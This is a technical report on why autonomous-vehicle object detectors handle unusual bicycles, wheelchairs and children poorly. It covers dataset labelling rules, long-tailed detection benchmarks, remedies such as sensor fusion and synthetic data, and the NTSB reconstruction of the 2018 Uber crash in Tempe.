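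A detector is likely to be uncertain about a recumbent, so searching for images with high uncertainty should turn up some unusual bicycles. This works less well when the detector misses the recumbent entirely, because the detector may then report no uncertainty about the image. Searching by class can't separate recumbents from other bicycles if the only label for both is "bicycle".

Some cyclists have no labels because of where they were when the data was recorded. Argoverse 2's annotators labelled only objects on or within five metres of the mapped area where cars can drive, so a recumbent on a cycle path through a park gets no box. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so a low handcycle behind a parked car would often have no label until it came into view. The nuScenes cars also carried extra lidars to cover their blind spots,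 but the company never released that data because of quality problems. The public version therefore has less information about cyclists close to the car than the sensors collected.

### What labelling rules do to an unusual bicycle

KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open, Argoverse 2 and MicroVision have no separate class for recumbents, tricycles or cargo bikes. Annotators have to put these vehicles in a broader class or leave them out.

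If annotators label a recumbent "bicycle", the detector still learns that this shape is a bicycle. But developers can no longer find the recumbents in the dataset, so they can't easily measure recall on them or notice that there are only a few. Without subtype labels, it is hard to check whether a dataset has the variety of bicycles that Argo AI and the League of American Bicyclists asked for.

Leaving an object unlabeled is worse than merging it. If a cargo bike appears in a training image without a box, the training process treats that part of the image as background and penalizes the detector for a false detection when it correctly reports the bike. A few such images may do little damage, but they push the detector toward missing cargo bikes, which images without cargo bikes would not do.

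The written instructions sometimes determine which of these happens. The first Argoverse dataset (*Argoverse*, 2019) defines a bicycle as a "non-motorized vehicle with 2 wheels" that its rider propels by pushing pedals, and a bicyclist as "a person actively riding a bicycle". Taken literally, this definition excludes tricycles and electric bicycles. Rasch and Pai's rules for MicroVision are broader in some ways and narrower in others.

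| Type | *Argoverse*, read literally | MicroVision |
|---|---|---|
| Two-wheeled recumbent | Bicycle | No special rule, so presumably a bicycle |
| Tandem | Bicycle | One cyclist, however many riders |
| Tricycle | Excluded, because it has three wheels | Bicycle |
| Electric bicycle | Excluded, because it has a motor | No special rule |
| Handcycle | Excluded if it has three wheels | No special rule |
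| Large cargo cycle for deliveries | Excluded if it has a motor or a third wheel | Excluded as too rare |

Annotators may not have followed the *Argoverse* wording strictly. One could easily decide that a tricycle was close enough to a bicycle, while another might choose a different class, so the label would depend on the annotator.

Researchers can drop even well-labelled objects when they turn a dataset into a test. For its detection task, *nuScenes* merges similar classes and removes any with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which reduces the 23 classes to 10. Bicycles narrowly qualify, with 11,859 boxes in the published count, but wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices do not, so missing every wheelchair user in the dataset doesn't lower a detector's score. Annotators also drew a single box around each bicycle rack instead of labelling the bicycles in it, and the team removed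 the lidar points inside racks when it trained its own lidar detector.

Quality checks can catch some mistakes. Scale AI, which labelled nuScenes, used several rounds of checks but never documented them. The nuTonomy team then did its own, which included looking at every object of unusual size and correcting errors by hand. The team might well have noticed a 2.5-metre tandem, but a checker who expected a bicycle to be about 1.7 metres long could also have shortened a correct box. Huang and colleagues surveyed 78 driving datasets and found that imbalanced classes and inconsistent or insufficient annotations were recurring weaknesses.

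Automatic labelling can also leave out unusual bicycles. Drawing three-dimensional boxes by hand is slow, so some researchers run several existing detectors over new recordings and use their combined output as labels. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* that one such system, MS3D++, discards cyclists while refining its labels. They used a modified version that keeps cyclists, but it still missed them more than anything else. The detectors they trained on these labels did better than the labels, so such errors don't always carry over in full. But if all the original detectors overlook velomobiles, the new labels won't contain any.

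### MicroVision: a dataset made for cyclists

Rasch and Pai created MicroVision to collect images of road users that other datasets neglect, so it is a useful test of how much a deliberate effort can achieve. They recorded video between July 2024 and June 2025 with a camera mounted on the handlebars of a bicycle or e-scooter, or held by a pedestrian. From the video they took 8,706 images of nearly 2,000 separate scenes.

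The dataset has five classes: pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooter rider, bicycle without a rider and e-scooter without a rider. The cyclist class covers a bicycle together with at least one person travelling on it, even if they are waiting at a traffic light. If the person gets off and pushes the bicycle, annotators draw one box for a pedestrian and another for a bicycle. Separating bicycles with riders from those without is useful for predicting motion, because a parked bicycle will stay where it is.

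Rasch and Pai counted tricycles as bicycles because Swedish vehicle rules classify them that way. They left out large delivery cycles, a standard precaution in machine learning, because such a rare type would have unbalanced the dataset. A separate class with a dozen examples would have been of little use, but they could have put delivery cycles in the bicycle class, as they did with tricycles. They don't say whether they removed the images that contained delivery cycles. Any such images left in the dataset would have trained the detector to treat delivery cycles as background.

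Their rule for attachments puts a child seat inside the cyclist's box but leaves out larger things that people push or pull, such as suitcases and child buggies. If annotators applied this rule to bicycle trailers, a detector that drew its box around the bicycle and left out the child in the trailer would match the label exactly. Rasch and Pai do list bicycles with trailers among the distinctions a future version could add.

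A detector proposed boxes in the video, the researchers used these boxes to choose frames, and three people corrected the labels. The team then retrained the detector on the corrected images and repeated the process. People checked everything that reached the dataset, but a bicycle that the detector never found in the video was less likely to be included.

To measure how consistently people apply the rules, the three annotators independently labelled the same 258 images. Rasch and Pai report their agreement on classes as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

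κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the proportion of cases in which two annotators agree and p_e is the proportion expected from chance alone. If they agree 90 percent of the time and chance would give 50 percent, kappa is 0.8. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. The last column gives the average overlap between their boxes, where 1 would be an exact match.

| Class | Kappa, all sizes | Kappa, small objects | Box overlap |
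|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Cyclist | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| E-scooter rider | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Bicycle without a rider | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| E-scooter without a rider | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Annotators agreed well about people riding but much less about parked vehicles, which often stand in dense rows and hide one another. Most of the riders were presumably on upright bicycles, and the paper has no separate figure for tricycles, so it can't show whether annotators recognized tricycles consistently.

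MicroVision covers one city, mostly by day and in good weather, and has camera images but no lidar or radar. But its 14 percent share of cyclists shows that researchers can fix the shortage of *ordinary* cyclists by recording where people cycle. Rasch and Pai also mention an older dataset from China, the Tsinghua-Daimler cyclist dataset, which has more than 20,000 labelled cyclists. Neither figure shows how many of the bicycles were unusual.

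### Scooters, wheelchairs, handcycles and children

E-scooter riders are the best example of a rare class that has become less rare in training data. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) found no benchmark dataset for them when they began work on *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*. Existing detectors could find the riders but labelled them pedestrians, which is a serious error because a scooter moves much faster than someone walking. The team recorded 83 encounters from a car with six cameras, and a web search added only 229 images. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) still described these riders as "largely unrepresented" in detection benchmarks. MicroVision now has 5,091 boxes for them, slightly more than for cyclists.

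Rental scooters filled city streets within a few years, and researchers responded by giving their riders a separate class. Recumbents and handcycles are unlikely to become that common, so a developer that wants hundreds of examples will probably have to seek them out, for instance by recording at a recumbent rally or paying owners to ride past its cars.

Wheelchair users account for only 503 boxes in the nuScenes count, or 0.04 percent. Annotators labelled two frames a second in 20-second scenes, so those boxes could come from as few as 13 people. That is far too few to cover manual and powered chairs, people pushing themselves and people being pushed by a companion, let alone unexpected movements.

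A nuScenes annotator could plausibly label a handcycle as a bicycle, a wheelchair or a personal mobility device, a class with only 395 boxes. The detection task excludes the last two classes, so a handcyclist given either label would be left out. Whether a three-wheeled cycle is included as a bicycle might therefore depend on whether its rider is disabled.

Children are scarce too. The nuScenes dataset has 2,066 boxes for children on foot and 208,240 for adults. It labels a child on a bicycle only as "bicycle", so it doesn't record how many child cyclists it contains. Children ride smaller bicycles and sit lower, which gives a lidar less to hit, and they are more likely to wobble. A developer might want to know whether its detector finds them as reliably as it finds adults.

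### Recording from a bicycle

A bicycle with sensors can go where cyclists go, including paths and car-free streets that a test car never enters. Simons helped equip one called the SenseBike at Delft University of Technology, partly to gather more data on cyclists. It needed three lidars because the rider's body blocks the view of any single one. The sensor frame also tilts whenever the bicycle leans into a corner. Simons chose rotating lidars for the rear partly because their scan pattern resembles the one in the main car datasets, which should make detectors easier to transfer.

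Finkbeiner and colleagues recorded a dataset in Munich from a similar bicycle, the FUSE-Bike. Of the dataset's roughly 18,200 labeled boxes, 2,496 mark cyclists, or about 14 percent. That is many times the share in nuScenes, but cyclists are still the rarest of the three classes, behind vehicles and pedestrians. Most other datasets recorded from bicycles serve different purposes. Some, for example, label the road surface and its surroundings, and one tracks overtaking cars.

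Data recorded from a handlebar is harder for carmakers to use because a detector learns how objects look from a particular position. A sensor on a car's roof views a handcyclist from above, while a handlebar sensor, which in MicroVision was 1.0 to 1.5 metres above the ground, is nearly level with the rider. Someone recording on a cycle path will also mostly see other cyclists from the front or back, whereas a car at a junction often approaches them from the side.

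Finkbeiner and colleagues measured how much such changes matter. They took four lidar detectors that other researchers had trained on nuScenes and ran them on the FUSE-Bike data, first unchanged and then after extra training on automatically labelled recordings from the bicycle.

| Class | AP, unchanged detectors | AP after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 69–79 | 81–84 |
| Pedestrian | 28–52 | 60–71 |
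| Cyclist | 47–60 | 74–78 |

Cyclist AP rose by 18 to 27 points, compared with 2 to 13 for vehicles. The unchanged detectors also mistook many poles and plants for pedestrians, because these objects look more like standing people from a low sensor. Detectors trained on data from cars therefore lose accuracy when used on a bicycle, and they lose the most on vulnerable road users.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint, though, because the lidars and the city also differed. The bicycle carried two 128-beam lidars, while the nuScenes cars had one with 32 beams. The test set was small, with 86 frames from three sequences. The team also measured the change only from car to bicycle. A detector trained on bicycle data would probably lose accuracy on a car for much the same reasons, but how much is unknown. A carmaker could use such recordings most safely by adding them to data from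 its own cars, then testing on those cars whether recall on cyclists has improved. The recordings would help with unusual bicycles only if they include some.

### What companies hold privately

Companies' private datasets are far larger than the public ones. Wilson and colleagues kept Argoverse 2's labelled portion about as large as earlier public sets because most universities would struggle to handle more. Waymo Open covers 6.4 hours of driving, and Waymo's page now lists 12.6 million three-dimensional boxes in the same four classes. By the time of its pandemic-era Q&A, the company had driven more than 20 million miles, which is more than a million hours at an average of 20 miles per hour.

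Waymo Open has roughly 100 cyclist tracks per hour. Its scenes are probably busier than average, so suppose the rate in ordinary driving is ten per hour. A million hours would then produce ten million encounters with cyclists, and if only one cyclist in 10,000 rode a velomobile, about a thousand of those encounters would be with velomobiles. A robotaxi company with that much driving should have far more examples to use than the handful in a public dataset.

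A company still has to find unusual bicycles in its recordings, however. No company labels everything its cars record, and the tools that search the recordings depend partly on detectors that may have missed the bicycle. Companies also have not published how many recumbents, handcycles or cargo bikes their annotators have labelled. The shortage in public data is therefore weak evidence about what a robotaxi's detector has learned from, although it is good evidence about research models.

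## How much worse detectors do on rare types, and what narrows the gap

Research detectors score far lower on rare classes of road user than on common ones. On the nuScenes dataset, a widely used lidar detector scores 88.1 AP on cars, 48.5 on bicycles and 0.1 on personal mobility devices, a class that includes skateboards and Segways. Combining it with a strong camera detector raises those scores to 88.5, 77.3 and 42.3. No public benchmark gives separate scores for recumbents or tandems, so the scores for these classes have to serve as proxies.

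### How scarcity affects training

During training, a detector makes predictions for labelled examples. The training software combines the detector's errors into a single number, called the loss, then adjusts the detector to make the loss slightly smaller, and repeats this many thousands of times. Every labelled object contributes to the loss, so common classes dominate it. The nuScenes dataset has 493,322 boxes for cars and 395 for personal mobility devices, a ratio of about 1,250 to one. An adjustment that makes the detector slightly better at cars and much worse at personal mobility devices can still reduce the loss.

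Many detectors use a loss that gives less weight to objects the network already handles well. This helps, but the detector that scored 0.1 was using such a loss.

Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, trained the same lidar detector on different amounts of nuScenes data:

| Share of training data | Car AP | Bicycle AP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.3 | 4.3 |
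| 20% | 81.1 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 84.9 | 37.4 |

Car AP hardly changed, because even a tenth of the data contains tens of thousands of cars. Bicycle AP rose almost ninefold and showed no sign of levelling off. This is good evidence that detectors do badly on bicycles partly because they were trained on too few of them.

Scarcity also lowers confidence scores. Nearly every point in nearly every training scene has no personal mobility device, so the network learns to give that class low scores, and even a real device may score below the threshold.

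A detector can also discard a correct detection with a low score when a wrong one scores higher. Detectors often report several overlapping boxes for one object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others. If a detector reports a handcyclist as a pedestrian with a score of 0.5 and as a cyclist with a score of 0.4, suppression that works across classes keeps only the pedestrian box.

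Most datasets that label unusual bicycles label them as bicycles, so a detector doesn't have to tell a recumbent from an upright bicycle. Both also have wheels and pedals. Detectors should therefore do better on recumbents than on objects whose whole class is rare. But nearly all the bicycles a detector learns from are upright, so it may still give a recumbent a low score.

### The Long-Tailed 3D Detection study

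The most thorough test of rare classes is in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, last revised October 2026). The standard nuScenes benchmark merges the dataset's finer labels into 10 classes. Ma and colleagues instead used the finer labels to get 18 classes, including separate ones for children and pushchairs, and retrained about 20 existing detection methods on all 18.

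They sorted the classes into three groups by number of boxes: more than 50,000, between 5,000 and 50,000 (which includes bicycles), and fewer than 5,000. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true box's centre, and average precision (AP) is averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Unlike an overlap rule, this doesn't penalize bicycles for being narrow.

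The table gives AP for the lidar detector CenterPoint with the team's improved output layers, and for the team's combination of CenterPoint with the camera detector Co-DINO.

| Class | Group | Lidar only | Lidar and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Common | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Adult | Common | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Motorcycle | Medium | 62.8 | 80.7 |
| Bicycle | Medium | 48.5 | 77.3 |
| Construction vehicle | Medium | 24.5 | 40.0 |
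| Pushchair | Rare | 4.3 | 45.4 |
| Child | Rare | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Personal mobility device | Rare | 0.1 | 42.3 |

The camera detector cuts the gap between cars and bicycles from about 40 points to 11, and the gap between cars and personal mobility devices from 88 points to 46.

General improvements in detectors haven't solved the problem. CCF, a 2026 detector that uses both lidar and cameras, averages 79.8 on the common classes and 9.2 on the rare ones.

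Scarcity explains only part of the gap. nuScenes has more boxes for construction vehicles (14,671) than for bicycles, yet both systems in the table do much worse on construction vehicles. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VERIA*, point out that this class includes bulldozers, excavators and cranes, which have quite different shapes. A "bicycle" class with many recumbents, cargo bikes and velomobiles would probably be harder to learn than one made up of upright bicycles, even with the same number of boxes.

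Most of the labelled bicycles and motorcycles in nuScenes have no rider, so the bicycle score mostly measures how well a detector finds parked bicycles. The 395 boxes for personal mobility devices could come from as few as ten devices, and a different ten might give a score well above or below 42.3.

CenterPoint averaged 30.2 on the rarest classes in Argoverse 2, compared with 3.5 on those in nuScenes. Argoverse 2 has more examples in its rare classes, which Ma and colleagues think is the likely reason, although the two datasets also differ in their classes, sensors and cities.

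The combined system also does much worse on distant bicycles, scoring 81.3 within 30 metres but only 26.5 beyond that. For adults on foot, the drop is much smaller, from 90.2 to 63.9. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in just over two seconds, so bicycle detection becomes reliable at a distance not much longer than the car needs to stop.

### Partial credit for near misses

Calling a child an adult is a less serious mistake than failing to detect the child. Standard average precision (AP) treats the two alike, so Ma and colleagues added a metric that accounts for how closely two classes are related.

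It uses the hierarchy of classes in nuScenes. "Child" and "adult" both belong to "pedestrian", so they are one level apart. "Child" and "car" have nothing in common except that both are objects, so they are two levels apart. The team calculates AP for "child" three times:

- At level 0, any "child" report that isn't on a child is a false alarm. This is ordinary AP.
- At level 1, the calculation ignores "child" reports that land on adults or other members of the pedestrian group, instead of counting them as false alarms.
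- At level 2, it ignores "child" reports that land on any labelled object.

If the score rises a lot between levels 0 and 1, many of the false alarms were confusions between closely related types. With the combined system, the score for children rises from 32.1 to 44.7 at level 1, then only to 44.9 at level 2. The score for bicycles goes from 77.3 to 77.8 to 78.2, which means that few of the false "bicycle" reports are other road users. The remaining errors are mostly bicycles the system missed or background it mistook for bicycles.

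The credit works in only one direction. The metric does not lower the "child" score when the detector labels an adult "child", but a child labelled "adult" still counts as missed in that score. If a benchmark had a recumbent class, a detector that labelled every recumbent "bicycle" would score zero on it at all three levels, even though that label would be good enough for many purposes.

Recall that ignores the label is a better guide to whether detectors find rare objects at all. When any label within the group counts as correct, CenterPoint finds 95.5 percent of objects in the pedestrian group and 85.5 percent of those in the vehicle group. These figures are encouraging, but common classes make up most of both groups, and lidar detectors achieve high recall partly by reporting many false boxes.

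Ma and colleagues also counted the labels given to objects that had a detection within two metres. An early version of their system mostly mistook rare objects for the most common class in their group: cars among vehicles, adults among pedestrians, and barriers among movable objects. It sometimes labelled bicycles as cars, and the team suspects this happened because bicycles often stand next to cars. The count left out objects with no detection nearby, so it doesn't show how many objects the system missed entirely.

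By analogy, a detector would most often mistake a recumbent for an upright bicycle, which would do little harm. But it might label a velomobile as a car or a handcyclist as a pedestrian, and either error would make the software predict the rider's movement wrongly.

### How the lidar and camera detectors work together

A pushchair may return so few lidar points that even a person couldn't recognize it from them, while a camera detector can recognize it but is poor at judging its distance. The combination takes the position from the lidar and the class from the camera:

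1. CenterPoint processes the lidar data and produces three-dimensional boxes, each with a class and a confidence score.
2. Co-DINO separately processes the camera images and draws flat boxes on them, also with classes and scores.
3. The software projects each lidar box onto the image and pairs it with a camera box if the two overlap enough.
4. It discards camera boxes that have no partner. It keeps lidar boxes that have no partner, but multiplies their scores by 0.4.
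5. If a pair disagrees about the class, the software uses the camera's class and score with the lidar's three-dimensional box.
6. If a pair agrees, it adjusts the two scores to a common scale and combines them into one.

The last step uses this rule for a class c:

p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) ÷ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the class before either sensor provides evidence. Suppose the camera detector gives a bicycle a score of 0.4, the lidar detector gives it 0.3, and p(c) is 0.1. The value for "bicycle" is 0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 1.2, and the value for "not a bicycle" is 0.6 × 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.47. The combined score is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.47), or about 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the combined score is high enough to keep the bicycle, which either detector alone would have missed.

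The rule assumes that the two detectors' results are independent for a given class. That isn't quite true, since a distant or half-hidden bicycle is hard for both to detect.

Adding the parts one at a time shows where the improvement comes from:

| System | AP, all classes | AP, rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 39.2 | 3.5 |
| Also trained on broader classes, such as "pedestrian" | 40.4 | 4.3 |
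| Combined with Co-DINO | 48.1 | 16.9 |
| Co-DINO trained on extra images | 52.6 | 23.5 |
| Scores adjusted to a common scale | 54.9 | 27.1 |
| Scores combined with the rule | 57.0 | 29.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the camera detector and its extra training images. The last two steps may look slightly better than they are, because the team says it tuned them on the same validation set it used to report its results.

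AP on the rare classes fell from 29.2 to 9.3 when the team matched the boxes in space instead of on the flat image. Matching in space required estimating a three-dimensional position for each Co-DINO box, and errors in estimated distance made the matches unreliable.

The team also replaced Co-DINO's boxes with the correct ones to simulate a perfect camera detector, and AP on rare classes rose to 73.6. The lidar detector had therefore already located most of the rare objects, and the main remaining weakness was in recognizing them.

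Step 4 can discard correct detections of partly hidden cyclists. If the camera detector finds a low handcycle behind a parked car but too few laser pulses reach it, the software discards the camera's detection. Ma and colleagues show this happening with heavily hidden cars. Discarding such detections reduces false alarms and improves AP, but a real car might do better to slow down.

The combined system takes 360 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics processor, and a car at 10 metres per second travels 3.6 metres in that time. CenterPoint alone takes 323 milliseconds, so the combination adds only 37 milliseconds, but neither would be fast enough in a car without further engineering.

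All these figures are for research models. Waymo's robotaxis already combine cameras, lidar and radar in one network and have far more training data, so the scores, especially the lidar-only ones, are a poor guide to their performance. The scores don't transfer to Tesla's camera-only cars either. The study's camera-only detectors averaged below 5 on rare classes, but they were trained on a small public dataset, and much of their poor performance came from errors in estimating positions.

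### What nobody has measured

Two datasets come closer than the others to testing detectors on unusual bicycles, but neither does so. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) labels 90 rare classes in 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets. The classes include three-wheelers, bicycle trailers and wheelchairs, but not recumbents, tandems or cargo bikes. The benchmark also tests how well software can search for images, not how well a detector finds objects on the road. *BIKED* (2021) contains 4,500 bicycle designs and tests classifiers that sort them by type, but the classifiers work from design images and measurements, so traffic, distance and riders don't affect the results.

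The lack of separate scores matters because an average can hide a very large weakness. If a type makes up a share s of all cyclists, then

overall recall = (1 − s) × recall on ordinary bicycles + s × recall on the rare type

Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of ordinary bicycles but only 70 percent of a type that makes up 0.5 percent of the total. Its overall recall is 0.995 × 99 + 0.005 × 70, or 98.9 percent. But it is 30 times as likely to miss a rider on the rare type as one on an ordinary bicycle, and riders of the rare type account for 13 percent of all the cyclists it misses.

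A random test set would need about 4,000 cyclists to include 20 riders of the rare type. The Waymo Open dataset has 620 cyclist tracks, so it would contain about three. Deliberately collecting 20 such riders is more efficient than enlarging a random sample. A detector with 70 percent recall would miss about six of them, while one with 99 percent recall would most likely miss none, so this small test would be enough to reveal a gap that large.

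Researchers could also get a rough answer from existing data by using size as a substitute for finer labels. *VLMine* (2024), a study of how to find rare examples in the Waymo dataset, describes earlier work that did this by treating unusually large vehicles and unusually short pedestrians as rare. The same could work for cyclists, since tandems are much longer than upright bicycles. Lower recall for the longest cyclist boxes than for others at the same distance would suggest a problem with tandems and trailers. Length would not identify handcycles, which are only slightly longer than upright bicycles, but box height might.

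### Other remedies and their measured gains

Besides combining sensors, developers can rebalance their training data, add synthetic examples, or search their recordings for more real ones. Lee and colleagues tested synthetic bicycles, and Tsujimoto tested a search method. Parallel Domain (2022) tested both rebalancing and synthetic cyclists, but the company sells synthetic data, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

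| Remedy | Tested by | Data | Cyclist or bicycle AP before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector added to lidar | Ma and colleagues | nuScenes | 50.2 | 77.3 |
| Rebalanced image crops | Parallel Domain | nuImages | 39.5 | 57.2 |
| Rebalanced image crops | Parallel Domain | KITTI | 34.5 | 31.6 |
| Synthetic cyclists | Parallel Domain | nuImages | 39.5 | 52.1 |
| Synthetic cyclists | Parallel Domain | KITTI | 34.5 | 60.5 |
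| Synthetic cyclists added to rebalanced crops | Parallel Domain | nuImages | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| Generated bicycles, lidar only | Lee and colleagues | nuScenes | 57.1 | 59.9 |
| Generated bicycles, lidar and camera | Lee and colleagues | nuScenes | 54.0 | 60.3 |
| Targeted search for scenes | Tsujimoto | 20% of nuScenes | 7.5 | 11.2 |

The tests used different detectors, data and scoring rules, so their gains are only roughly comparable. A detector that starts from a low score is also easier to improve.

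Rebalancing is the easiest remedy because it needs no new data. The developer trains the network more often on scenes with rare objects, or cuts out pieces of images so that each class appears about equally often. The second method added almost 18 points to cyclist AP on nuImages but slightly reduced it on KITTI, a much smaller dataset.

However, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, an earlier version of the Ma study, that if rebalancing shows a network too many rare objects, the network will also report too many of them in ordinary traffic. One fix is to switch off rebalancing near the end of training. When they did this for the last quarter of CenterPoint's training, AP rose from 4.3 to 7.4 on rare classes but fell from 77.1 to 73.8 on common ones. PointPillars, an older detector, did worse on both rare and common classes after the same change.

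Another common method copies the lidar points of a real bicycle from one scene and pastes them into another. This works for classes with a moderate number of examples, such as bicycles, but Ma and colleagues report that it does little for the rarest ones. If the training data contains only three recumbents, pasting them into a thousand scenes doesn't give the network any new recumbents to learn from.

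Lee and colleagues tried to get around this by generating new objects. A vision-language model describes a particular subtype of the class, including the dimensions of a real product. An image generator adds the object to a street scene, and a vision-language model checks that it looks right. Other software then estimates the object's shape and converts it into artificial lidar points. A final check rejects the object if its size is too far from the description.

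Without these checks, bicycle AP in the lidar-only test fell as low as 55.9, below the 57.1 that the detector reached with ordinary copying and pasting. But the size check is loose, accepting anything within 50 percent of the stated dimensions. A tandem that should be 2.5 metres long could pass at 1.3 metres, which would teach the network the wrong shape.

This method is promising for unusual bicycles because a developer could ask for recumbents directly. But nobody has published a test of whether that improves the detection of real recumbents, and the gains for ordinary bicycles are modest. On a second dataset, from Lyft, bicycle AP rose from 5.1 to 6.3 in the lidar-only test.

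Parallel Domain renders entire virtual scenes, so it can include any number of cyclists. For the KITTI test, it added 43,435 synthetic cyclists to 734 real ones, and for nuImages, 129,236 to 1,168. The large gain on KITTI came from a detector that had very little real training data. On nuImages, rebalancing the real images helped more than adding synthetic ones, but doing both worked best.

The nuImages test also had only 238 cyclists, and the detector, YOLOv3, was already several years old. Parallel Domain's *Open Synthetic Dataset for Improving Cyclist Detection* lists some graphical faults, including bicycle wheels that sink slightly into the ground, but the company says these faults have little effect on detectors. The dataset doesn't divide its bicycles into types. Developers could easily add velomobiles to a virtual world, but these results don't show whether a detector trained on virtual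 velomobiles would recognize real ones.

A company with millions of miles of recordings may not need artificial bicycles if it can find real ones in them. Tsujimoto's method cuts objects out of camera images and uses a vision-language model to caption those that look unusual. It then selects scenes whose captions match a target such as "bicycle". With the same total amount of training data, selecting scenes this way raised bicycle AP from 7.5 to 11.2. Selecting unusual objects without a target raised it only to 7.8.

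This is useful for a developer that can't afford to label everything, but training on the whole dataset gave 37.4. The method also can't find a recumbent if the detector that cuts out the objects misses it.

Embacher and colleagues measured how hard such searches are. Their annotators inspected every image by hand, spending more than a minute on each and over 7,000 hours in total. The best text-based search scored 14.3 out of 100, where 100 would mean ranking every relevant image ahead of every irrelevant one. Searching with example photographs scored 8.3. The software was especially poor at finding small objects and telling similar subtypes apart, so a search for "recumbent bicycle" might return many upright ones. A company could still find the search worthwhile, because people can check the top thousand results far more quickly than a million images.

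Training on images from outside driving data may suit unusual bicycles best, because recumbents are rare in traffic but the web has plenty of photographs of them. In the Ma study, extra training images for the camera detector raised AP from 52.9 to 58.1 on the medium group, which includes bicycles, and from 16.9 to 23.5 on the rare classes. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Waabi, takes a similar approach, with a detector built around two large pretrained vision models, one to recognize objects and one to estimate distance. It averaged 27.6 on the rare classes, close to the Ma system's 29.2 and three times CCF's score. *SemLT3D* (2026) applies the idea to cars without lidar by training a camera-only detector to match the features of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images.

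Some types of object are rare in web images too, as Ma and colleagues point out, and most photographs of bicycles show upright ones. These photographs also tend to show the whole bicycle, close up and in good light, whereas a car may have to recognize a recumbent from a few dozen pixels at dusk.

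## Does the car need to know that the object is a bicycle?

Even with these remedies, a detector will sometimes fail to recognize an unusual bicycle. The danger to the rider then depends on how the car handles an object it can't classify. If the car measures the object's position and speed correctly, it can often avoid a collision without knowing what the object is. The danger is greater when the software's predictions depend on the object's class, as they did in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

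### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental self-driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

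The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and no sensor failed. Uber's software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted a path from the object's previous positions and from a goal that depended on the label. It usually gave vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them pedestrians and measured their speed, but it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

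| Time before impact | Distance to impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle (from radar) | No path predicted, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 74–52 m | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
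| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | less than 1 m | Bicycle | The operator starts to steer |

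The distances come from adding up the car's recorded speeds, which stayed close to 20 metres per second (45 mph) until the last second and a half. The NTSB gives slightly shorter distances of 107 metres at first detection and 74 metres at 3.9 seconds.

Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the first prediction after a change was usually "stationary". Herzberg was moving steadily sideways, and the road's dimensions suggest that she covered about 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. But the class changed several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, so the software never had more than a brief record of her movement.

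Losing the history was only part of the problem. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying her as a bicycle and had time to measure her movement, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The likely reason is that the goal it assigned to bicycles outweighed the sideways motion it measured, so the class made the prediction worse even while it was stable.

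That second was probably the car's last chance to stop within the software's braking limits. The software capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. From 20 metres per second, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop. It had 48 metres left at 2.5 seconds before impact and 28 metres left a second later.

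### What the braking delay added

When the software predicted a collision, the car could avoid it only by braking harder than its braking limits allowed. Uber had programmed the car to then hold back braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no warning when the delay began, and during that second the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres.

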